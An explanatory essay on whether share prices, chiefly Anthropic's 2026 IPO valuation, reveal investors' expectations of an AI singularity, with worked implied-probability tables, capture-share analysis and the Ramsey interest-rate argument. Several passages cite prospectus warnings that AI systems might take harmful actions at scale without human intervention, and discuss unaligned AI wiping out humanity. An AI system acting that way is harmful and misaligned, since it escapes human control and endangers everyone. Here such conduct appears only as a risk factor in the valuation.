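# Do stock prices reveal expected profits when a company might bring about a singularity?

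## What a share price is supposed to measure

Investors and economists commonly read a company's share price as an estimate of its future profits. This reading is harder to apply to the leading AI laboratories and the firms that supply them with chips and data centres, because part of their value depends on whether AI brings about a singularity-scale outcome, meaning a result of AI progress that multiplies world output, displaces most human labour, or ends human control or life. Economists developed the theory of share prices for companies that rise and fall within an economy that continues, so it is an open question how much of the theory holds when the economy itself might end.

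On 19 November 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, became the first major AI laboratory with publicly traded shares. Its initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public, was the largest on record, with 980 million shares sold at $83 each. The shares opened at $111.50 and closed that day at $97.17, valuing the company at roughly $1.75 trillion, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026).

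The price then swung widely. It hovered around $86 on the second day (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic stock teeters close to IPO price in second day of trading*). On 24 November it dropped below the offer price for the first time, falling to $75.61 before closing at $81.91 (Faisal 2026, *Anthropic Shares Sink Below $83 IPO Price*). It then recovered and reached a new high of $123.20 (Terrats 2026, *Is Anthropic's IPO a boom or a bust?*). On 4 December it was 45% above the offer price (Forlini 2026, *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*).

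Reports of the company's total value differ by hundreds of billions of dollars, probably because they use different share counts. The figure of $1.75 trillion fits a count of about 18 billion shares. This "fully diluted" count includes shares that employees and others could still obtain under options and similar agreements. Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion* (2026) uses the same basis for the value at the offer price. Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO*, put the first-day value at just over $1.3 trillion, and it dipped below $1 trillion on 24 November, according to Faisal's article. Both figures fit a count of about 13 billion shares. The fully diluted total is better to compare with future profits, because the holders of those options will have a claim on the profits too.

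Anthropic has no past profits to help us estimate what investors expect it to earn at a valuation of $1.75 trillion. In the first half of 2026 it took in $16.3 billion of revenue and made an operating loss of $693 million. Its net loss was $80.7 billion once items outside its day-to-day operations are included. In *Some quick thoughts on Anthropic, mega IPOs, and ‘existential risks to humanity’*, Ro (2026) takes these figures from the company's prospectus and makes the standard point that a valuation depends less on what a company has earned than on what investors expect it to earn.

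### A claim on future payouts

A share entitles its holder to a fraction of whatever the company pays out to its owners. Payouts include dividends, money the company spends buying back its own shares, and the proceeds if someone buys the whole company. Profits matter to a shareholder only to the extent that they become payouts, and it is doubtful whether the profits of a singularity would reach current shareholders at all.

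Most people who buy a share plan to sell it long before the large payouts arrive, but its price can still reflect those payouts. Someone who plans to sell in a year cares about that year's dividends and the price at the end of it. That later price depends on what the next buyer expects from the following year, and so on for each buyer after that. As long as nobody expects the price to outgrow the payouts forever, today's price ultimately depends on the payouts that buyers expect.

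Investors discount future money, meaning they value it at less than the same sum today, because money they have now can earn a return in the meantime. If they require 10% a year, $110 next year is worth $100 today, and a dollar due in ten years is worth about 39 cents. A company that pays its owners the same sum every year forever, starting next year, is worth that sum divided by the required return. At 10%, a value of $1.75 trillion corresponds to payouts of $175 billion a year.

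Anthropic is unlikely to pay anything so soon. Its leases and other deals already commit it to spending $900 billion on computing power and infrastructure, $70 billion of it within 12 months (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic to debut on Wall Street with a $1.5 trillion valuation*). If the first payout comes ten years from now, the yearly payout must be about $413 billion to justify the same price. If investors require a return of 8% instead of 10%, about $280 billion is enough. We can't tell from the price alone which of these payout streams investors expect.

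Growth makes the calculation even more sensitive to small changes in assumptions. When payouts grow at a steady rate g and investors require a return r, the value of the company is next year's payout divided by (r − g). If the gap between r and g narrows from 5 percentage points to 3, the value rises by two-thirds. Anthropic's shares rose by about 63% between the low of 24 November and the high that Terrats gave. A modest change of opinion about long-run growth would produce a rise of that size, so the rise doesn't prove that the price was wrong on at least one of the two dates.

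Nobody knows what the payouts will be, so investors estimate an expected value by multiplying each possible payout by its probability and adding up the results. A one-in-ten chance of $1,000 has an expected value of $100, even though it will pay either $1,000 or nothing. A share price can therefore depend partly on an outcome that nearly every shareholder thinks will not happen.

### The efficient market hypothesis

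The usual reason for trusting a share price to contain a sensible estimate is the efficient market hypothesis, which claims that prices already reflect available information, so nobody can reliably profit from that information. The hypothesis relies on competition between investors. If a share trades for less than the evidence warrants, investors who have studied the evidence can buy it and expect a gain, and their buying raises the price until the expected gain is gone. Investors who think the share is overpriced can sell it, or borrow shares and sell those, which pushes the price down.

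The American economist Eugene Fama gave the hypothesis its standard form in a 1970 review, *Efficient Capital Markets*. He distinguished three versions by the information that prices reflect:

- In the weak form, prices reflect the history of past prices. Studying charts of a share's earlier movements earns no reliable profit.
- In the semi-strong form, prices reflect all public information, such as company accounts, news and published research. An investor who reads Anthropic's prospectus carefully gains no edge over the price, because others have read it too.
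- In the strong form, prices reflect private information as well. Even an employee who has seen the test results of an unreleased AI model could not profit by trading on them.

Few economists defend the strong form literally, but it matters for AI laboratories because much of the evidence about the pace of progress is held inside the companies. Trades by insiders are one way that evidence could affect the price, though they are a noisy signal. *Anthropic shares fall below their $83 IPO price for the first time* (Dina, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and its president, Daniela Amodei, each sold more than $280 million of stock in the offering. An outsider cannot tell from these sales whether they thought the price was high, because founders with nearly all their wealth in one company have good reason to sell some of their stock at almost any price.

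Under all three forms, an efficient price can still turn out to be badly wrong, as long as nobody could have known in advance whether it was too high or too low. The hypothesis also doesn't apply in a simple way to the $83 that the first buyers paid, because a company and its bankers choose the offer price before open trading begins. Ro cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that the average newly listed share rises about 19% on its first day; Anthropic's rose 17%. Investors can't freely exploit this pattern, because they can't buy as many shares as they like at the offer price. Ingram (2026), in *Things to think about as Anthropic stock goes up and/or down*, relays a CNBC report that orders for Anthropic's shares came close to $500 billion, and adds that experienced investors ask for far more shares than they want because they know they will get only some of them. The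 orders are therefore a poor measure of what investors thought the company was worth.

### The joint hypothesis problem

Ritter's figures also show that investors who held the average newly listed share for three years did about 21% worse than the market. Terrats notes that 11 of the 15 largest flotations in the United States since 2006 were trading below their offer price after a year. These figures raise the question of whether new shares are predictably overpriced, since under the semi-strong form investors should not be able to profit from public information like this.

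The fact that new shares did 21% worse than the market may reflect a pricing mistake, but only if they should have earned as much as the market. Investors accept lower average returns on some assets, such as those that hold their value in bad times. If new listings had some feature that investors were willing to pay for in this way, the shortfall would be the normal price of that feature rather than a mistake. Deciding which explanation is right requires a model of the return that each kind of share should earn.

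Any test of market efficiency also tests the model used to define the right price, which is known as the joint hypothesis problem. A failed test does not show whether the market is inefficient or the model is wrong. A pass is also ambiguous, because an error in the model can hide an error in the price. Fama described this problem himself, but he did not think it made the research worthless. Economists can still learn a good deal about how fast prices respond to a takeover bid, for example, because almost any reasonable model predicts nearly the same normal return over a day or two.

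The remarks about Anthropic's first week show the problem on a small scale. Dina quotes investment manager Peter Andersen, who told Reuters that the offering "probably came in overpriced" and that the later fall was the real price discovery. Ten days after that fall, the shares were 45% above the offer price. This does not refute him, because news had arrived in between and he may yet prove right. No agreed model of Anthropic's proper value exists to settle the matter.

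Economists can check their models of ordinary companies against decades of returns on thousands of shares. No such record exists for a singularity-scale outcome, so a model of what shares in an AI laboratory should be worth in that event rests on reasoning alone. Someone who finds the price absurd can always doubt the model.

### The pricing rule

The model that economists start from fits in one sentence. The price of a share is the sum, over all possible futures, of the probability of each future, times the weight that investors give to money in it, times what the share pays out there. In symbols, with the possible futures numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on:

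price = p₁m₁x₁ + p₂m₂x₂ + p₃m₃x₃ + …

Here p is the probability of a future, and x is the total payout to present shareholders in that future, discounted to today at the ordinary rate. The state weight, m, is what investors pay today for a dollar delivered in that future, relative to a dollar delivered in the ordinary future, so m is 1 for the ordinary future. Economists call the underlying quantity the stochastic discount factor.

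An example shows why the weights are needed. Suppose that next year brings either normal times or a slump, with equal probability, and ignore discounting. One security pays $100 only in normal times, and another pays $100 only in a slump, so each has an expected payout of $50. But an extra dollar does more for people in a slump, when they lose jobs and savings, so suppose that investors give the slump a weight of 1.5 and normal times a weight of 1. The security that pays in normal times then costs 0.5 × 1 × $100 = $50, and the one that pays in a slump costs 0.5 × 1.5 × $100 = $75. Similarly, people knowingly pay more for fire insurance than they expect to get back, because the money comes when they need it most.

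A slump and normal times are equally likely here, but reading the two prices as forecasts would make the slump seem more likely, by 75 to 50. A probability read straight from prices is called a risk-neutral probability, and it combines how likely an outcome is with how much investors value having money if it happens.

People usually suppose that a share price equals discounted expected profit. It does if every m is 1, because the weights then drop out and the rule becomes p₁x₁ + p₂x₂ + p₃x₃ + …, which is the discounted expected payout. The equality holds for all securities only if every m is 1. A security that pays one dollar in a single future and nothing in any other has a price of p × m and an expected payout of p, so the two are equal only when m is 1. The same argument works for every future. For a particular company, a weight above 1 in one future might by chance cancel a weight below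 1 in another.

Analysts who value companies seldom write the weights down. They use a higher discount rate for riskier businesses, which has much the same effect as giving less weight to the futures where those businesses do well. This shortcut works for the ups and downs of the ordinary economy, but much less well for one remote future in which money itself may have a different value. Ro, for example, argues that the risk of extinction is no reason to sell shares, since in that event "having money might not be your biggest concern". In the pricing rule, this means giving that future a weight close to zero.

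### A worked example

In this example, a company is priced at $1.75 trillion, as Anthropic was at the end of its first day of trading, and has only two possible futures. In the first, AI is an important but ordinary technology. The company's ordinary value, V, is what it would be worth today if no singularity-scale outcome were possible, which in this case is $1.5 trillion. In the second, a singularity takes place with the company at its centre, and the company's present shareholders end up with wealth of X = $100 trillion, also discounted to today. That is about twenty times the $5.1 trillion value of Apple, the most valuable listed company at the time of Anthropic's flotation.

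Both inputs are assumptions, chosen because they are round numbers. V matches Anthropic's value at the offer price, but the match has no significance. Enthusiasts do talk about figures of the same order as X. Ingram, for example, mentions an "addressable market" (the total spending that a company might compete for) of more than $40 trillion.

Let p be the probability of the singularity and m the weight on money after it. The pricing rule gives

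price = (1 − p)V + p m X

With m set to 1, so that a dollar after a singularity counts the same as any other, this rearranges to

p = (price − V) / (X − V) = (1.75 − 1.5) / (100 − 1.5) ≈ 0.0025

The result, about 0.25%, is an implied probability, meaning the probability an outcome must have for an observed price to be correct under stated assumptions. Although p is small, multiplying it by the payoff X gives about $250 billion, a seventh of the price.

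The figure is also sensitive to the estimate of V. If V is $1 trillion instead, the same price gives (1.75 − 1) / (100 − 1), or about 0.76%, three times as much. Suppose two analysts put V at $1.35 trillion and $1.65 trillion, each within 10% of the original figure, which would be close agreement for a young company that makes a loss. Their implied probabilities are 0.41% and 0.10%, a fourfold difference. This happens because p depends on the gap between two large numbers, the price and V, and only the price is observable.

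The swings in Anthropic's own price illustrate the same point. The table applies the formula to each swing, using about 18 billion shares and the same X and m as before.

| Moment (2026) | Share price | Value of company | Implied p if V = $1.5 trillion | Implied p if V = $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offer, 18 November | $83.00 | $1.50 trillion | 0% | 0.51% |
| Open, 19 November | $111.50 | $2.01 trillion | 0.52% | 1.02% |
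| Close, 19 November | $97.17 | $1.75 trillion | 0.25% | 0.76% |
| Day's low, 24 November | $75.61 | $1.36 trillion | below zero | 0.36% |
| High reported on 4 December | $123.20 | $2.22 trillion | 0.73% | 1.23% |

A probability cannot be below zero, so an ordinary value fixed at $1.5 trillion does not fit the whole period. V probably changed. Dina links the November fall to a wider sell-off in technology shares, and investors also had ordinary business matters to weigh. Terrats notes that two clients supply nearly a quarter of Anthropic's revenue, and that the number of customers spending at least $100,000 a year rose from about 950 to over 11,900 in 12 months. Some trading was unrelated to expected profits. The index provider MSCI was adding Anthropic to its global indexes at the end of November, and funds that copy an index must buy the shares in it. Dina cites an estimate that these funds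 could take up to 30% of the shares on offer.

The formula gives a more robust result when it is run in the other direction, from a probability to a price. Someone who accepts V = $1.5 trillion, X = $100 trillion and m = 1, and puts the chance of this singularity at 10%, should value the company at 0.9 × 1.5 + 0.1 × 100 = $11.35 trillion. That is more than six times the first-day price, and no plausible change to V would close the gap. Either investors collectively think this singularity is much less likely than 10%, or they expect a far smaller reward from it than X and m imply, or the price doesn't reflect what they think.

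### Three claims about the price

People who argue over AI and the stock market tend to hold one of three positions.

One view is that share prices aggregate investors' beliefs even about a singularity. Traders who think the market underrates the chance of one can buy shares in AI companies and grow rich if they are right, perhaps well before any singularity, as other investors come to agree with them. With trillions of dollars at stake, many people have a reason to look for such an error. On this view, if prices imply a low probability of a singularity, that is good evidence that well-informed investors consider it improbable, and anyone who thinks it more likely should explain why so few investors have made the trade.

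The opposing claim is that prices cannot reveal expected profits when the outcome is a singularity. Shareholders might not receive the profits, or might have no use for them, and traders who see an error in the price might be unable to hold their position long enough to gain from it. If m or X is close to zero, raising p from 1% to 50% barely changes what the singularity adds to the price, so a calm stock market is no evidence that a singularity is unlikely.

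A middle position holds that prices are an imperfect but useful gauge. On this view, nobody should infer a probability from a single share price, for the reasons shown in the table. But an observer who states their assumptions can rule out some combinations of p, m and X, as in the 10% case. They can also learn more from how prices change when news arrives, or from how different assets move relative to one another, than from any single valuation.

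## Whether shareholders would receive the profits

A company could bring about a singularity and leave its shareholders with very little of the wealth. In the worked example they received X = $100 trillion, which assumes that they keep everything the company creates. Let W be all the wealth the company creates, discounted to today, and let the capture share, c, be the fraction that goes to its present shareholders. Then X = c × W. Competitors, suppliers, later investors and governments can each reduce c, and a catastrophe could reduce it to zero.

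### Customers, chipmakers and new investors

If several laboratories sell AI that can do an engineer's work, each can win customers by charging less than the others. Prices then fall towards the cost of running the models, and customers keep most of the benefit, as they usually do with new technologies. *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (William Nordhaus, 2004) estimates that American innovators kept only about 2% of the total benefit from their innovations between 1948 and 2001. That figure is an average over the whole economy, and a laboratory that reached a singularity well ahead of its rivals might keep a much larger share.

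Researchers disagree about how far AI will follow this pattern. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) compares the developers of large AI models to early railways and utilities, which built infrastructure at enormous cost, then had to sell it at commodity prices while their customers gained most of the value. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) assumes that developers will keep more of the value. Anyone can rent similar chips, so competition holds down the return on computing power, but a trained model and its brand are hard to reproduce and can earn a lasting markup. The leading laboratories were still making losses, so the paper treats this markup as a bet that the market will remain concentrated.

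A singularity also gives rivals a new way to catch up, because they could use advanced AI to build competing products. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) suggests that firms with market power over the inputs to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost any work a person can, might make huge windfalls, but perhaps only until competitors using AGI compete the gains away. A short lead could still be worth a lot to shareholders if the early profits were large enough.

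The gains might also go to suppliers. Suppose two laboratories have equally good models and both want more chips than manufacturers can produce. Each will keep raising its bid until an extra chip costs about as much as it earns, so most of the gain goes to the chipmaker. If electricity is the scarce input, power companies gain in the same way. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) argues that value is concentrated in chips for now, but will move towards the sale of AI output as supply catches up and used chips compete with new ones. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) finds, in a mathematical model, that cheaper computing always raises the profits of the company that provides the AI model, though it can lower the profits of businesses that build on that model. Shareholders in a laboratory would therefore benefit if computing power were plentiful when the singularity came.

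Anthropic already passes much of its revenue to suppliers. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that in the first half of 2026 the company spent $2.4 billion on serving its customers and $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research. Together these were about three-quarters of its revenue. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that in the third quarter the company bought $5 billion of short-term computing power and had an operating loss of $567 million, after an operating profit of $974 million the quarter before.

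Its future commitments are much larger. The prospectus that Anthropic filed on 26 October put them at up to $750 billion, and the total of about $900 billion given earlier comes from an amended version of 10 November. About half of that total is due before the end of 2030 and the rest by 2045, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Anthropic must pay much of this money even if its customers buy little, and many of those customers can leave with little or no notice. Missing some payments could also put it in default on other agreements, according to Mills's *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (2026).

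These contracts increase shareholders' potential gains and losses. If demand is lower than expected, Anthropic has to pay its suppliers before shareholders get anything. But if AI becomes far more valuable and the contracts fix the price of computing, Anthropic will still pay the old price, and its shareholders will keep gains that would otherwise have gone to suppliers.

To pay for all this, the company may need to issue new shares, which makes each existing share a smaller fraction of the company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand, far less than its commitments. Revenue and loans could cover the rest, but suppose instead that a company worth $1.75 trillion sells $350 billion of new shares. Existing shareholders now own five-sixths of it. If the price was fair, the sale itself has lost them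 nothing, because the company has an extra $350 billion in cash. If a singularity later brings shareholders $100 trillion, the existing ones receive about $83 trillion. They may still gain from the sale, since the extra computing power could make that outcome more likely.

### What the company owes its owners

Investors normally assume that a company's managers are trying to make money for them. The leading AI laboratories have told investors not to take this for granted.

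When OpenAI set up a company to raise money from investors in 2019, it limited their returns to 100 times what they put in. It also had investors and employees sign agreements that its mission came first, "even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake". The company's operating agreement, which *Not For Private Gain* quotes, put the duty to the mission above any obligation to make a profit. According to heise online's *Investments are donations*, OpenAI's website warned investors that they could lose all their money and should think of an investment as a donation, because it was hard to know what role money would play in a world with AGI.

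That warning covers two separate risks. A company that puts its mission before profit may pay shareholders less, which lowers X. The future role of money is also uncertain, so the state weight m could be low even if shareholders received every dollar they were owed.

In October 2025, OpenAI became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must also pursue a stated social purpose (OpenAI, *Our structure*). It no longer limits investors' returns, though a nonprofit foundation with a 26% stake still oversees it (*OpenAI completed restructuring freeing it to go public*).

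Anthropic is a public benefit corporation as well. Its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people its conduct affects and against its stated purpose, which is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly so that humanity benefits in the long term. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus of 26 October, also sets out an unusual division between voting power and ownership:

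| Class of share | Holder | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public and other investors | One per share | Yes |
| N | Mostly strategic business partners | None, unless the law requires them | Same as Class A |
| F (a single share) | A company belonging to the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | None |
| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake | Elects a majority of the directors | None |
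| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | None |

Investors who buy Class A shares on the stock exchange get a claim on the profits but very little say over when the company pays them out. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic plans no dividends, so for the foreseeable future shareholders can get cash only by selling their shares. Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs* highlights another risk from the prospectus, which is that shareholders who want dividends may find it difficult to replace the directors.

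In *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, Ortutay (2026) asked outside experts how much these duties would matter in practice. The law professor Stavros Gadinis compared the situation to Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter. Musk offered so much more than the company seemed to be worth that its directors would have breached their duty to shareholders by refusing, even if they thought he was the wrong owner. A public benefit charter is meant to give directors more freedom to refuse such an offer. The same freedom would let Anthropic's board hold back a profitable model that it considered dangerous, or give away products it could have sold.

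The board has wide leeway in measuring public benefit, so the charter could also cost shareholders very little. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told Ortutay that the real test will come if public benefit becomes costly. No public benefit corporation has yet had to choose between profit and public benefit with trillions of dollars at stake. In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors could value the shares at a discount because of the structure.

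Anthropic's charitable pledges have a smaller effect on shareholders' payouts. The company has promised at least 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund, and a 5% gift would reduce other shareholders' payouts by at most about a twentieth. The founders have committed to give away 80% of their wealth, but this doesn't reduce what other shareholders receive.

### Taxes, seizure and catastrophe

Governments would have strong reasons to claim part of the wealth. If AI displaced most human labour, they would lose the taxes that workers pay while more people needed support. Taxing AI companies would be an obvious response, though not every government could do it. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* points out that British and European customers often buy from an American or Irish company, so the profit leaves the country before their governments can collect ordinary corporate tax on it. This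 is less of a problem for the United States, where the companies are based.

A government might also take over the company. The US Constitution requires "just compensation" when the state seizes private property, and courts usually base this on market value. If the company's market value were $1.75 trillion, shareholders might receive about that much just before the company went on to create $100 trillion. They would then miss the payoff that had justified part of the share price.

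Anthropic's shareholders might not be compensated if the US government took control of the company. Porcaro (2026) argues in *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?* that the government could seize only the Class F and Class T shares, which control the company but have no claim on its profits. The government would have to pay for control, but perhaps far less than the whole company is worth. Ordinary shareholders would keep their shares and might struggle to win compensation, because they bought into a company whose directors could already put other goals ahead of profit. Porcaro accepts that the move would be legally novel, that courts might be sceptical, and that it may be unlikely to happen soon.

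Relations between Anthropic and the government are already poor. In February 2026 President Trump said that he had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company refused to allow some military and surveillance uses. The Department of War then designated the company a national security risk. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but an appeals panel upheld the designation in September, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company warns investors of "political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" over its stance on safety. This dispute over who decides how the military may use AI falls short of nationalisation, but it makes a takeover easier to imagine than it was a few years ago.

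All of these possibilities assume that courts will still enforce shareholders' legal claims. A singularity could end that enforcement, and shares might then still exist but entitle their owners to nothing. This could happen through a war or a coup, or because a group that controls advanced AI has no need to honour old contracts. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that AI could concentrate power and wealth in ways that "destabilize the geopolitical order".

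Extinction would leave no shareholders. Anthropic says in its prospectus that people inside and outside the company fear advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and that AI systems might take harmful actions at scale without human intervention. It also expects AI to "rapidly transform every sector of the global economy", more than industrialisation or electricity did. Both passages appear in ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026). An investor who believes the prospectus therefore has reason to expect an enormous W and to fear that c will be zero.

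We can't tell from disclosures of this kind how likely the company thinks a catastrophe is. Companies list risks in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so they tend to include even remote ones. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic plays the danger down, mentioning existential risk only briefly to sound like a normal company. Nolan notes that Dario Amodei has elsewhere put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%.

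### The case against using stock prices

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) make several of these points in their essay *Against using stock prices to forecast AI timelines*. They argued that trying to infer expectations about AI from share prices is "simply futile", and recommended looking at real interest rates instead. Some of their objections have become weaker since they wrote the essay in January 2023.

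They gave most weight to the danger of unaligned AI, meaning AI that does not pursue the goals its developers intended. If it wiped out humanity, shares would be worthless. Anthropic's flotation does not weaken this objection. Suppose investors saw a 10% chance of extinction and no chance of a profitable singularity. With V at $1.5 trillion, the company would be worth 0.9 × 1.5 = $1.35 trillion. An observer could not tell from that price whether investors feared extinction or just valued the company's ordinary business slightly less.

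Chow and colleagues also doubted that companies would keep the profits even if all went well. They noted that OpenAI capped its investors' returns and that other firms might sign a "Windfall Clause", a promise to share extreme profits. OpenAI has since removed its cap, which weakens this part of the objection. They also thought it extremely plausible that a state would try to nationalise a company with truly transformative AI, and that concern is at least as strong now.

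Another objection was that the leading developers were private. If investors had expected OpenAI to build transformative AI within a year, no share index would have shown it. This objection has weakened more than the others, because Anthropic's shares now have a public daily price. But OpenAI had still not listed its shares when Anthropic did, and Anthropic's price mainly reflects what investors expect of Anthropic. If they think Anthropic has a one-in-three chance of leading a singularity, should one happen, and would otherwise be worth its ordinary value, the implied probability of a singularity led by any company is three times the figure from the formula.

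The essay also discussed which company's shares an observer should look at, since each share price depends partly on factors specific to that company. Anthropic is a more direct bet on advanced AI than Alphabet, whose value also depends on search advertising. But Anthropic's price still depends on its customers, its computing contracts and its dispute with the government, so looking at Anthropic instead reduces the problem only a little.

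Their remaining objection was that it is unclear whether the prospect of transformative AI would raise or lower share prices, since faster growth could raise the interest rates at which investors discount future profits. Listing a company on the stock market does not resolve this uncertainty. Comparing the share prices of AI companies with those of other companies avoids part of the difficulty, because higher interest rates would affect both groups.

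### A small share of a vast sum

The usual reply to all these worries is that shareholders don't need to keep much of the value AI creates. Tobias Baumann made this argument in *What does the stock market tell us about AI timelines?*, after the AI program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. He considered the claim that superintelligent AI had a 10% chance of arriving within ten years. Such an AI could do all economically relevant work better than people, so he estimated it would create value equal to a large fraction of world output, then about $78 trillion a year. If the company that built it kept only 5% of this value, it would be worth far more than any existing company.

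His figures give $3.9 trillion a year, which is 5% of $78 trillion. At the 10% required return used earlier, a company that paid this out every year forever, starting next year, would be worth $39 trillion. If the payments started in ten years instead, it would be worth about $17 trillion, which is still several times the value of any company today. Both estimates leave out the growth that superintelligent AI would bring.

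Baumann saw no sign of such sums in the price of Alphabet, which owned AlphaGo's developer DeepMind. Its shares had roughly doubled since early 2014, but so had an index of large technology companies. He concluded that investors confidently rejected the 10% claim. He accepted that a government might take over or regulation might limit profits, but thought these possibilities would reduce the expected value "by a bit, but not by orders of magnitude", since neither was certain.

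He is right that uncertainty limits the effect of any one leak. If there is an even chance that the state takes everything, the expected payoff falls by half, which matters little when the payoff is vast. Several moderate leaks can have a much larger effect when they occur together, however. Suppose customers get 60% of the wealth and suppliers get half of what remains. New investors then take a fifth of the rest, and taxes a quarter of what is left after that. Finally, there is a one-in-three chance of seizure without compensation and, if that is avoided, a one-in-four chance of catastrophe. The expected capture share is

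c = 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.75 × 0.67 × 0.75 ≈ 0.06

None of these invented numbers is extreme, but together they imply that shareholders can expect only 6% of the wealth. If W = $100 trillion, that is still $6 trillion, four times the ordinary value of the company in the worked example.

A lower capture share raises the probability that fits a given price. If shareholders keep a fifth of the $100 trillion, then X = $20 trillion, and with the price, V and m as before the formula gives

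p = (1.75 − 1.5) / (20 − 1.5) ≈ 0.014

The implied probability rises from 0.25% to about 1.4%, although neither the price nor the technology has changed. The table repeats the calculation for other capture shares.

| Capture share | Payout to shareholders (X) | Implied probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $100 trillion | 0.25% |
| 50% | $50 trillion | 0.5% |
| 20% | $20 trillion | 1.4% |
| 6% | $6 trillion | 5.6% |
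| 4% | $4 trillion | 10% |
| 2% | $2 trillion | 50% |

Someone who puts the chance of this singularity at 10% can therefore accept the first-day price as correct if they expect shareholders to keep about 4% of the wealth. If they expect shareholders to keep 20%, they should value the company at 0.9 × 1.5 + 0.1 × 20 = $3.35 trillion, nearly twice that price.

The results become very sensitive at the bottom of the table, where X is close to V. With a capture share of 1.5%, shareholders would be no better off after a singularity than in the ordinary future. With a smaller share they would be worse off, so a higher chance of a singularity would lower the price. Baumann's reply depends on W being large enough to keep X well above V. If W were $1,000 trillion, shareholders with a capture share of 2% would still receive $20 trillion, and the implied probability would be 1.4%.

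## What money is worth after a singularity

The implied probabilities so far use a state weight, m, of 1, which values a dollar received after a singularity the same as any other dollar. One reason to doubt this is OpenAI's warning that nobody knew what role money would play after AGI. A shareholder might receive a fortune in a world where everyone already has plenty, or a smaller sum in a world where they have lost their job and need every dollar. Investors should be willing to pay much more today for a dollar in the second world.

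Economists work out m from how much investors will be able to consume. The standard model uses a number called curvature, written γ (gamma), for how quickly the value of an extra dollar falls as people get richer. With γ = 1, a person who consumes twice as much values an extra dollar half as much. With γ = 2, they value it a quarter as much. In general,

m = (consumption in that future ÷ consumption in the ordinary future)^(−γ)

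If a singularity multiplies investors' consumption by ten and γ is 1, then m is 0.1. If it halves their consumption and γ is 2, then m is 4.

| Investors' consumption, compared with the ordinary future | m if γ = 1 | m if γ = 2 | m if γ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten times as much | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Twice as much | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| The same | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Half as much | 2 | 4 | 16 |

The formula uses the consumption of the investors whose trading sets the price. Their consumption could fall even if world output rose tenfold.

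These weights can badly distort a probability inferred from prices. If investors believe that a singularity has a 1% chance and m is 0.1, the risk-neutral probability is (0.01 × 0.1) / (0.01 × 0.1 + 0.99 × 1), or about 0.1%. If m is 4, the same belief gives about 3.9%. Someone who mistook these figures for investors' forecasts would think that investors in the second case considered a singularity nearly forty times as likely.

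The weight could also be zero, either because humans are extinct and nobody is left to spend the money, or because people in a "post-scarcity" economy can already consume as much as they like (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026, *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*). A higher chance of either outcome lowers the prices of all assets that pay out on a given date by the same proportion, so the ratios between those prices don't change. Comparing AI shares with other shares therefore removes most of the evidence that investors expect extinction, although it also helps to remove the effect of interest rates.

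### The Ramsey rule

In their January 2023 essay *AGI and the EMH*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued for watching real interest rates. Their argument against stock prices was an appendix to that essay. The argument for interest rates used the same idea about the value of a dollar, but applied it to the choice between spending now and later.

If people expect their consumption to grow by 3% over the next year and γ is 2, an extra dollar next year is worth about 6% less to them than a dollar now. They will lend only if the real interest rate makes up for this, and they will want some further reward for waiting. People who expect to be much richer therefore save less and borrow more, which pushes the interest rate up. Economists call the result the Ramsey rule:

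r = ρ + γg

Here r is the real interest rate, g is the growth rate of consumption, and ρ (rho) is impatience, or how much people prefer to have things sooner. A yearly risk of extinction adds to ρ, because there is less reason to save for a year that might not come. In the essay's example, people think humanity has a 50% chance of being extinct next year. At an interest rate of zero, someone who borrows $10 would repay only $5 on average, so everyone would want to borrow. The rate would have to reach 100% for the average repayment to equal the $10 borrowed.

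Both good and catastrophic AI should therefore raise real interest rates, although they push share prices in opposite directions. Low long-term real rates are evidence against both, but high rates alone can't show whether people expect good or catastrophic AI.

A singularity would raise the real interest rate by a large amount. With ρ at 1% and γ at 1, growth of 2% a year gives a real rate of 3%. Growth of 30% a year, a common benchmark for an AI-driven boom, gives 31%. Real rates never went above 5% in the data Chow and colleagues used.

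### What interest rates implied in 2023

The 30-year real interest rate in the United States was below zero in March 2022 and 1.6% at the end of that year. In autumn 2021 the British government sold a 50-year inflation-protected bond at a real rate of −2.4%. Investors who expected either explosive growth or extinction within those decades would have had little reason to lend at these rates.

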